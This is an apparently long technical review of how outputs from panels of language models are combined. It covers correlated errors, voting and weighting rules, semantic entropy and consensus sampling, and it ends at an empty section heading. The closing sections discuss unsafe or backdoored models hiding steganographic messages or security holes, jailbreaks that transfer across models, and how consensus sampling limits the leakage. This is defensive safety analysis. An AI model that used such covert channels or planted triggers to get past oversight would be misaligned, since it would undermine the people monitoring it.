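Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average on Helm was 60%.

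Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree one third of the time. Most of the HuggingFace questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to 12.7%, but pairs of models actually agreed 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

The chance figure assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If three wrong options account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the mistakes on a question, two models with nothing else in common will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the 60% may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because the models vote for the same wrong option either way.

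Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Kim and colleagues' statistical fit predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the Helm questions they both miss. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Or the questions strong models still miss may mostly be those with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. In either case, replacing weak models in a voting group with strong ones reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

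Overall agreement rates make it hard to tell whether models make the same mistakes, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, however different their mistakes are. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a similarity measure that avoids this problem. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. A model that puts 51% on option B and 49% on option C therefore differs from one that puts 99% on B, although both answer B. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

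Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues graded other models against a single model's answers. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, because it marked their answers as correct whenever they repeated the grader's mistakes.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of language models loses when its members make the same mistakes. The nine models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

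The average correlation between two members' errors was 0.39. The nine members were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the effective-votes formula. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%, a difference of two items in 1,000. Kohli had to break 11 tied votes arbitrarily.

The best member beat the panel in three further tests. It scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% on a second set of sentence pairs, 91.2% to 88.7% on choosing the more plausible explanation of an event, and 95.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two AI responses.

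Unanimity was a useful sign that an answer was right, but a much weaker one than if the members' errors had been independent. All nine members gave the same answer on 319 items in the main test, and they were right on 90.9% of these. When at least one member dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

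Kohli simulated a panel whose members voted independently, to see how accurate it would have been. For each member, he counted how often it gave each of the three answers when the correct answer was "implies", and did the same for the other two correct answers, counting separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers. He then drew each member's vote at random according to its own counts, regardless of the other votes, 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel's accuracy was about 94%, 22 percentage points higher than the real panel's.

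Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, to account for some items being harder than others. He estimates that these differences in difficulty explain only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. Both figures are probably too low, because an item that people find easy can still be hard for language models. The simulation also misses any variation in difficulty within a level, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that such variation makes even separately developed computer programs fail together more often than independence predicts. The 22-point gap therefore measures how far off the independence calculation is, but a better voting rule might not be able to recover it.

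The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because people can disagree about the right answer to an item. If the first sentence says that a man is asleep on a bench and the second that he is outdoors, one reader may think the first implies the second, while another thinks he could be indoors. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. All nine members were wrong on 51 items, 36 of them from this group, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer.

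But contested items do not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine members were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, they were worth 1.99. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item in the main test, and these were worth 5.8 independent votes. He drew them independently, so their shortfall from ten comes only from differences between items, and it is much smaller than the models' shortfall.

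Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking the members to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This is consistent with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed. But if more accurate models make more similar mistakes, newer panels won't necessarily do better.

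### Right answers that lose the vote

In a larger panel of newer models, voting was less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

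At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Many of the correct minority answers could therefore be lucky guesses, so the evidence doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. It also doesn't support their claim that no rule can recover those answers without labelled questions, because they tested only a plain majority vote, in which the two weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, counted as much as Gemini.

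Some of the shared failures had causes that no voting rule could fix. A few questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Another had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above", even when those options were correct.

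A panel can also give too much weight to one point of view if several members are closely related. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five belonged to one, Qwen2.5-VL. If those five call a bus red, four unrelated models correctly call it orange, and the other eight scatter their votes, red wins even though only one family supports it.

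Depending on the test, the best model was right but the vote was wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions. Bugaud attributes these errors to related models outvoting the correct answer. He therefore combined each family's answers into one before holding a vote among the families. This corrected 18% to 26% of these errors, so family size explains some of them. Most remained, either because several families made the same mistake or because weaker families outvoted the best model.

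Voting by family also introduced errors. On the main test, VQAv2, it corrected about a quarter of the 2.5% of questions where the vote had overruled the best model. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on the 48% of questions where the vote and the best model had both been right, because weak families gained influence. Overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%.

### The average member and the best member

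A panel can succeed or fail depending on whether researchers compare it with its average member or its best one. The averages below are calculated from the individual models' published accuracies.

| Panel and test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues: 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
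| Bugaud: 17 models, VQAv2 (general image questions) | 78.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Bugaud: 17 models, TextVQA (text in images) | 72.5% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Bugaud: 17 models, GQA (relations between objects) | 57.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |

In all five cases the vote beat the average member, by between 4.5 and 13 percentage points. It clearly beat the best member only on TextVQA. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer can expect the average member's accuracy after picking one model at random, whereas getting the best member's accuracy requires knowing in advance which model to pick.

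Kohli uses this distinction to explain an apparent conflict with Verga and colleagues (2024), who reported that panels of smaller models judge better than a single large model. He says they compared their panels with the average individual judge, which a panel beats easily because voting removes the members' individual quirks.

Results on one test are a poor guide to which model will be best on another. LLaVA-NeXT was the most accurate of Bugaud's 17 models on GQA but the third worst on TextVQA. Among Kohli's judges, Qwen3-32B did best on the main set of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on RewardBench. To find the best model for a task, a developer therefore needs labelled questions from that task, possibly many. On the 305 legal questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly better than every other model, but the next three were statistically indistinguishable.

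Voting is a reasonable protection against picking a bad model when the developer has no labelled questions. If the developer has enough labelled questions to identify the best model on the panel, using that model alone may work better, and it costs far less than running the whole panel. Remedies for shared errors also need to beat the best single model, but researchers often report only how much a new rule improves on a plain majority vote.

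### Choosing members that differ

Kohli found that taking only the best judge from each of the seven developers gave 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at a correlation of 0.60. On average, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies.

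Bugaud found a clearer family pattern among the vision-language models, with an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them on VQAv2. But choosing the best model from each of the eight families produced no gain. With votes weighted by accuracy, the smaller panel matched the full panel of 17 on GQA and did slightly worse on the other two tests. It used fewer than half as many models, which is a good reason to keep only one per family.

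Choosing models by measuring which ones fail together works better than choosing them from different companies. The three least correlated of Kohli's nine judges were worth 1.95 independent votes, about as many as an average group of five. But measuring errors requires labelled questions, and a weak model can differ greatly from the others just because it makes more mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues' method accounts for both accuracy and overlap in errors, but its gain on medical questions was small.

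### Weighting members by accuracy

A panel can also give its better members more say. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out how much more. For questions with *K* options, a member that is right with probability *x* should have the weight

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

Weighting each vote according to its member's accuracy is provably optimal if the members' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed and the options appear in random order. On a yes-or-no question, a vote from a member that is 90% accurate multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 9, and a vote from one that is 70% accurate multiplies them by 2.33. The stronger member should therefore outvote two of the weaker ones, whose combined factor is 5.4, but not three, whose combined factor is 12.7. If all members are equally accurate, as repeated samples from one model are, the best rule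 is a plain majority.

In practice, weighting the votes helped little. Kohli's judges ranged only from 64% to 72% in accuracy, so their weights were nearly equal, and weighting raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Bugaud's models differed much more in accuracy, but weighting still added less than half a percentage point on each test. These weights correct for differences in skill, but when several members make the same mistake, each of their votes still adds to the total for the wrong answer.

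The usual way to find the weights is to test each member on labelled questions. It is also possible to estimate them from unlabelled answers, because accurate members tend to agree with each other. Suppose three members answer yes-or-no questions, err independently and are equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no. Let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which members 1 and 2 agree, minus one. This equals (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs, so

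(2x₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, each *c* is 0.36 and each member must be 80% accurate. Suppose instead that all three members are still 80% accurate and member 3 errs independently, but members 1 and 2 always give the same answer. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for members 1 and 2 and only 68% for member 3, so the two copies get all the influence.

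The best-known method for unlabelled answers, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979, also assumes independent errors. It alternates between estimating the correct answers from the members' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers, until both stop changing. On Kohli's main test it scored 70.7%, against 72.0% for a plain majority. Its best result was a gain of 0.8 percentage points on the explanation task, where it still trailed the best judge.

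### Using the pattern of agreement

The way members agree can be evidence about the answer. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two members vote as follows.

| Votes of the two members | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 25% | 30% |
| One yes, one no | 70% | 10% |
| Both no | 5% | 60% |

Each of the two members is right 60% of the time when the answer is yes and 65% of the time when it is no. Yet when both vote yes, the answer is more likely to be no, because they both vote yes more often when the answer is no. If a third, independent member with 70% accuracy votes no, the majority is two to one for yes, but the probability that the answer is no is 74%.

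Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use this kind of information. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes many yes-or-no variables that influence each other in pairs. Let v_j be 1 if member *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For each possible correct answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

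exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k),

where the second sum covers every pair of members. The number h_j is member *j*'s tendency to vote yes, and W_jk is the tendency of members *j* and *k* to vote yes together. The rule computes how probable the actual votes are under each answer, allows for how common each answer is, and chooses the more probable one. If the W values are the same for both answers, the pair terms cancel and the rule becomes a weighted vote. If they differ, as in the example above, particular combinations of votes count for or against an answer.

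A panel of six models has six h values and 15 W values for each of the two answers, yes and no. Adding the overall frequency of yes answers gives 43 numbers to estimate, so the method needs many questions. It does not need labels, because it estimates the correct answers at the same time, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on three yes-or-no tasks with six models, fitting it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items.

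| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues presented a later version with more judges at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and it was 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a weighted vote. On the summaries, the simpler form, with the same W values for both answers, scored 80.6% and the more complicated rule scored 80.1%, so most of the gain there did not depend on the added complexity.

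These gains seem to contradict Kohli, who argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about 2.2 effective votes. His evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The effective number of votes summarises the average correlation between errors, so it omits information that a particular combination of votes may contain. Kohli also didn't test an Ising model. The closest rule he tried used labelled items to give less weight to members whose errors overlapped, and it gained between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points on three tests but lost 2.5 on the fourth.

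However, neither version of the Ising study compares its results with the best single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best judge beat a plain majority by up to 6.5 percentage points, so a rule could do much better than the majority and still barely match one well-chosen model. The Ising rule may have done better than that, but the published results don't show it.

Bugaud makes this comparison. He trained a small program on labelled questions to choose among the five answers with the most weighted support. It chose based on how many models and model families supported each answer, how accurate those models were, and how far the answer led or trailed its rivals. He tested it on questions he had kept out of its training.

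| Test | Accuracy-weighted vote | Best member | Trained selection | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 95.1% |
| TextVQA | 85.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| GQA | 64.0% | 64.3% | 66.5% | 83.4% |

The trained selection beat the best member on all three tests, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. An ordinary vote already achieved most of the lead on TextVQA, so the benefit of training is clearest on GQA. Even there, the trained selection closed only about an eighth of the gap between the weighted vote and a perfect choice among the members' answers.

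### Using predictions of other members' answers

Another approach is to ask each member to predict the others' answers. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia. Suppose 80% of a group choose Philadelphia and expect 95% of the group to do the same. The other 20% choose Harrisburg but know that most people get it wrong, so they expect 80% to choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it. The *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, picks the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted, which here is Harrisburg.

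The surprisingly popular rule depends on a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a minority among five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. They asked each model 335 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question 25 times, and pooled the 125 votes per question. They tried a plain majority, the surprisingly popular rule, the most confident answer, and votes weighted by either stated confidence or predicted popularity.

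No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single answer. The models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged whether their own were right, and their stated confidence rose with agreement about as much as with accuracy. On 35 expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. According to an appendix, the rule produced large gains on these questions, but the results for individual models don't show any.

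Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models chose the same letter much more often than chance would predict, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, since the prompts have no correct answer. Models can evidently share arbitrary tendencies despite differences in training.

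The question sets are too small to rule out useful gains. With 100 questions, the margin of error is around eight percentage points, about as large as the improvements from the Ising model. A vote among 25 samples from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, was right on 80% of one set of factual questions, compared with 74% for its average sample. The forecasting questions are also a harsh test of voting, because the models did no better than chance on events after their training, and no voting rule can find an answer that none of the members has any information about.

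Ai and colleagues estimate the models' predictions of each other's answers instead of asking for them. They use a large set of unlabelled answers and count how often one model gives a particular answer when another gives the same or a different one. They also find that the surprisingly popular rule is no better than a plain majority for language models. They argue that the rule works for people because human crowds have systematic biases, which are weaker in language models.

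Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, is a modified version using the same estimates. They prove that it has an advantage over majority voting under certain assumptions, and report that it and two related rules consistently beat a majority vote on general knowledge questions, choices between AI responses, and a maternal health task. The related rules use the estimates to approximate each member's accuracy, then apply the weights above. As with the Ising model, beating a majority vote doesn't establish that the panel beats its best member.

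### What the rules need to know

The need for labelled questions often decides which rule a developer can use.

| Rule | What it needs besides the members' answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing |
| Best single member | Labelled questions from the same task |
| One member per company | Knowledge of who built each model, plus labels to choose the best from each |
| Members with different errors | Labelled questions, to see which members fail together |
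| Weights based on measured accuracy | Labelled questions |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Many unlabelled questions, and errors that are close to independent |
| Ising model | Many unlabelled questions, preferably with a small labelled set as a check |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | Many unlabelled questions |
| Trained selection among answers | Many labelled questions |

Some methods need more labels than their descriptions suggest. Bugaud describes voting by family as training-free, but acknowledges that its weights depend on accuracies measured against correct answers. Labels can also be expensive or wrong, as with the contested sentence pairs. A rule fitted to one task may not suit another.

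As Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out, a voting rule that uses only the members' answers cannot reliably distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. In Kohli's main test, 29 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts were unanimous. The other 251 had at least one dissenting vote that a better rule might have used, although the dissenter was not always right.

A developer can estimate how often unanimous verdicts are wrong by using questions with known answers. They would have to check about 300 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

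## How can systems vote when there are too many possible answers?

A majority vote works only if correct systems give matching answers, which they rarely do when the task is to write an essay, a program or a plan. Ten correct programs for sorting a list, for example, may hardly share a line. No answer then gets more than one vote, so the vote has no winner even though every system is right.

A wrong answer can also win through *vote splitting*, when correct members divide their votes among many good answers and the rest agree on a bad one. Self-consistency works on arithmetic because correct answers match and mistakes vary, but correct answers can vary too when the *option space*, the set of all outputs a member could give, is very large. Suppose an operator asks a panel for a plan to move a database. Each member has an 80% chance of writing one of 20 good plans, all equally likely, and a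 20% chance of writing the same bad plan, which deletes the old database before checking the copy. Each good plan gets about 4% of the votes and the bad one gets about 20%, so a large panel will almost always choose the bad plan, although four in five members are right.

Coding agents do make repetitive mistakes of this kind. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 programming tasks and counted the tasks on which each model kept producing the same wrong fix. GPT-5 did this on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models did.

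Developers can avoid vote splitting by grouping outputs that amount to the same answer, or by choosing the output most similar to the others. These methods work best on programs, because a computer can compare how they behave. But every member's vote then depends on the same method of comparison, and an error that most members share still wins the vote.

### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

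In the extreme case, no way of counting votes helps. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Each member picks one at random, and members with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good. Any rule that looks only at which answers match is then as likely to return the bad answer as any other, so 1% of its answers are bad, the same rate as for a single member.

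Waiting for two members to agree doesn't change this. At least two of three members pick the same answer in only 2.98% of cases, and in 1% of those cases that answer is still the bad one.

If the members could recognise any two good answers as equally acceptable, a panel of three would fail only when at least two picked the bad one, which has a probability of 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or 0.03%. A perfect method of comparing answers would therefore cut the error rate by a factor of more than 30. Real methods fall between these two cases. Members might also hold an approval vote, marking every proposal they find acceptable, but that too requires them to recognise good answers.

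### Grouping answers by meaning

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, rather than wording, because a model can express one idea in many ways.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the steps. The system draws five answers to a question. A separate language model checks each pair and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the *semantic entropy* is

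−Σ p_c ln p_c.

The entropy is 0 if all five answers mean that a meeting is on Tuesday, 0.50 if four mean Tuesday and one means Wednesday, and 1.61 if all five give different days. A system can abstain when the entropy is high, or return an answer from the largest group.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample. It does much worse on errors that a model repeats. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it scored only 0.58 at telling wrong answers from right ones on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where 0.5 is chance. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the sample sets whose answers all share one meaning are wrong. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a detector based on semantic entropy did no better than chance on errors that every sample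 shared. Althoubi adds that these errors were no rarer in larger models.

The model that groups the answers is also a new shared point of failure. If it misses the difference between "5 mg a day" and "5 mg twice a day", it adds votes for the wrong dose to the votes for the right one. But two good long texts, such as essays, rarely imply each other completely, because each makes some point that the other leaves out. A strict test therefore puts each one in its own group, and the votes split again.

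### Grouping programs by what they do

Programs are easier to compare because a computer can run them. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) groups programs that give identical outputs on the same inputs. Comparing the programs' text would be unreliable, because an edit as small as changing "<" to "<=" can change the result, and two programs with no lines in common may behave identically.

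For each task, Ravuri and Amarasinghe generated 50 programs with GPT-4o and 50 with Claude 3 Haiku. They also had GPT-4o write test inputs, without the correct outputs. They ran every program on every input and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. If the largest group's share of the 100 programs reached a set threshold, the system returned a program from that group. Otherwise it abstained.

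On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the average program was right 35% of the time. Always returning a program from the largest group raised this to 51%, and 69% of the problems had at least one correct program among the 100. With a threshold that allowed 2% errors, the system solved 36.8% of the problems and mostly abstained on the rest. With a threshold that allowed no errors, it solved 15.6%.

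Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe the 2% as the error rate among returned answers, but their figures better fit an error rate over all 212 problems. The system solved about 54 problems when allowed 1% errors and 33 when allowed none. If the 1% limit applied only to returned answers, a single error among 55 would have exceeded it. Applied to all 212 problems, the 2% limit would permit four wrong programs among about 82 returned, or 5%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds using the correct answers, and no errors in 33 answers is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

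Most of the remaining errors appeared in many programs. On HumanEval, an easier test, four wrong programs passed the threshold, all because the models had misread the task. Adding one clarifying sentence to each task fixed all four. On LiveCodeBench, programs that overlooked the same constraint often agreed, much like the AI-written programs that used the wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

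Behavioural grouping can still split the vote when a problem accepts several outputs, such as a list in any order, because correct programs can end up in different groups. Ravuri and Amarasinghe excluded seven such LiveCodeBench problems.

The test inputs are another shared point of failure. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, *m* random tests miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. When δ is 1%, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and the system groups a faulty program with a correct one. Inputs written by a model may do worse than random ones if they omit the same special cases that the programs mishandle.

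*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) guards against invalid tests by holding another vote. The model writes several programs to check test inputs, and the system keeps an input if at least 75% of the programs accept it. This doesn't help if the model has misread the rules, because the programs will probably contain the same mistake.

In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate the inputs by *fuzzing*, which means altering inputs automatically and keeping those that make a program run new parts of its code. They then run 18 candidate programs on the inputs, measure how often each pair gives different outputs, and divide the programs into two groups. The system returns the program in the larger group that differs least from the others in that group.

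This raised GPT-5 nano's accuracy on a later version of LiveCodeBench from 82.5% to 87.1%, and GPT-4.1 nano's from 44.6% to 46.1%. It beat a vote based on model-written tests for six of seven smaller or older models. It was also faster, taking 47 minutes with one model, while the vote based on model-written tests took 2.7 hours. However, the fuzzer explores only one of the 18 programs, so if that program has no code for a special case, the fuzzer may never produce an input that triggers it.

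When a system can get feedback on its attempts, it may be better to use groups of similar answers to pick varied attempts than to vote. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) generates up to 200 programs per round, selects up to ten that differ as much as possible, and uses an evaluator's feedback on them to write better ones. This way, a correct program can succeed even if no other program resembles it.

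### Choosing the output most like the rest

Grouping requires a decision about whether two outputs count as the same. *Minimum Bayes risk* avoids this by measuring how different they are. If d(y, y_j) is the difference between output *y* and sample *y_j*, the method returns the sample with the smallest average difference from all *n* samples:

R(y) = (1/n) Σ d(y, y_j).

*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that this is an ordinary plurality vote if d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others. With a finer measure, similar answers can count in each other's favor without matching exactly.

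Suppose four members write different good plans and two write the same bad one. Any two good plans share 60% of their steps, and a good and a bad plan share 30%. A plurality vote picks the bad plan, which gets two votes while each good plan gets one. Minimum Bayes risk picks a good plan, because a good plan has an average similarity of 0.48 to the other five plans, compared with 0.44 for the bad plan. If a seventh member also writes the bad plan, the averages become 0.45 for a good plan and 0.53 for the bad one, so the bad plan wins against four good ones. The method reduces vote splitting, but an error shared by a minority of members can still win.

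For ordinary text, a program can turn each output into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) tested this on MATH-500, where exact voting is also possible. When the method compared only the final answers, agreement between embeddings came close to exact voting at every number of samples tested. This shows that the method can stand in for a vote, but it doesn't show that the most typical essay is the best one.

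Choosing the output most similar to the others makes all the members depend on one measure of similarity. "Back up the data, then delete it" and "delete the data, then back it up" contain the same words and may get similar embeddings. The method also works against a member that is right for unusual reasons, because its output resembles few others.

The methods above return one of the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) shows that if answers have a suitable structure, a system can instead calculate the best compromise, even if it matches none of the samples. If the answers are lists of symptoms, for example, the system could keep each symptom that appears in most of them. The paper finds that such compromises outperform choosing among the samples. Plans are harder to combine this way, because sensible steps from different plans may conflict.

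### Asking a model to find the consensus

*Universal self-consistency*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts all the samples into one prompt and asks a language model to pick the most consistent one. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) uses it as a comparison method for HotpotQA because its free-form answers are hard to convert into a standard form that a program can count.

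Loo tested Gemini models with a similar method of choosing answers and found only small gains in accuracy. The questions had short answers that a person can check, so the results are weak evidence about essays or plans.

This method is the easiest to apply, but it gives one model the final decision. That model may pick the longest answer or repeat the panel's mistake. If three members each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions, von Neumann's formula gives their majority vote an error rate of 2.8%. Using a model that miscounts the votes 5% of the time would raise that rate to 7.5%.

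### Consensus sampling

A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write a particular text, including one that another model wrote. It multiplies the probabilities it gives to each successive fragment. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) use these probabilities to compare outputs without finding matches or judging meaning.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* focuses mainly on harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output. A program may contain a hidden security hole, or an image may carry a secret message (*steganography*). In a talk of the same title (Kalai, 2025), Kalai explains that a person can't look at a picture of a cat and give the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat, but an AI model can. If one model was far more likely than the others to produce an output, that is a reason for suspicion.

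The operator has *k* members, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, *R*. In each round, the system:

1. picks a member at random and draws one output from it;
2. has every member calculate its probability of producing that output;
3. divides the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*;
4. returns the output with a probability equal to that ratio, and otherwise starts another round.

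If no output is accepted after *R* rounds, the system abstains.

Suppose there are three members and the operator assumes that two are safe. If their probabilities for an output are 4%, 5% and 6%, the ratio is 4.5/5, so the system accepts it 90% of the time. If one member gives an output a probability of 30% and the other two give it 0.01% each, the system accepts it 0.1% of the time.

The safety guarantee follows from the ratio. In each round, the system draws an output with probability equal to the average of all *k* members' probabilities, then accepts it with probability equal to the ratio above. The chance of drawing and accepting a given output is therefore the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the *s* safe members, however the others behave. Over *R* rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the safe members' average risk.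 If their average risk is one in a billion and *R* is 10, the panel's risk is at most one in 100 million.

The guarantee also limits hidden messages. An unsafe member can only influence which of *R* outputs drawn from safe members the system returns, or whether the system abstains. It can therefore convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per use, or two bits when *R* is 3, and more over repeated uses.

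### A bound that cannot remove a shared risk

Kalai and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler rule, which uses the median. Give each output a probability proportional to the median of the members' probabilities for it. Let *S* be a set of safe members that make up more than half the panel. Their *overlap*, Δ(S), is the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any of them gives. It is 1 if the safe members are identical and 0 if no output is possible for all of them. For any set *U* of unsafe outputs, the median distribution's risk satisfies

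p_med(U) ≤ (1/Δ(S)) × Σ p_i(U),

where the sum covers the members of *S*. This holds because safe members are a majority, so the median always lies between their lowest and highest probabilities. If two of three members are safe, with an overlap of 0.5 and a risk of one in a million each, the panel's risk is at most four in a million. The median rule is only a starting point, since there is no known efficient way to sample from it. Consensus sampling replaces it with a method that developers can run, and its safety bound doesn't require knowing the overlap.

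Neither method helps with the 99-to-1 case. Three members that each choose uniformly among the same 100 answers have an overlap of 1 and a risk of 1% each. If all three count as safe, the median bound is 3%, which is worse than the 1% risk of using one member. The actual risk remains 1%, because the median of three identical distributions is the same distribution. Consensus sampling also leaves the risk at 1%, because all three probabilities are equal, so the ratio is always 1 and the system accepts the first answer it draws.

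The result changes if each member has a different bad answer. Suppose all three give 1% to each of the same 99 good answers, but each puts its last 1% on a different bad one. When a member produces its bad answer, the other two give that answer a probability of zero, so with *s* set to two, the system never accepts it. Consensus sampling can remove a risk that only one member has, but not one that all of them share.

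Kalai makes a similar point about current models. He says a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, may have around a 5% chance of working on them. Multiplying that by ten gives a useless bound. The same jailbreak also often works on many models. The method is better suited to *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An attacker trying to beat a panel of three with *s* set to two would have to plant the same trigger in two of the models.

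### When the members rarely overlap

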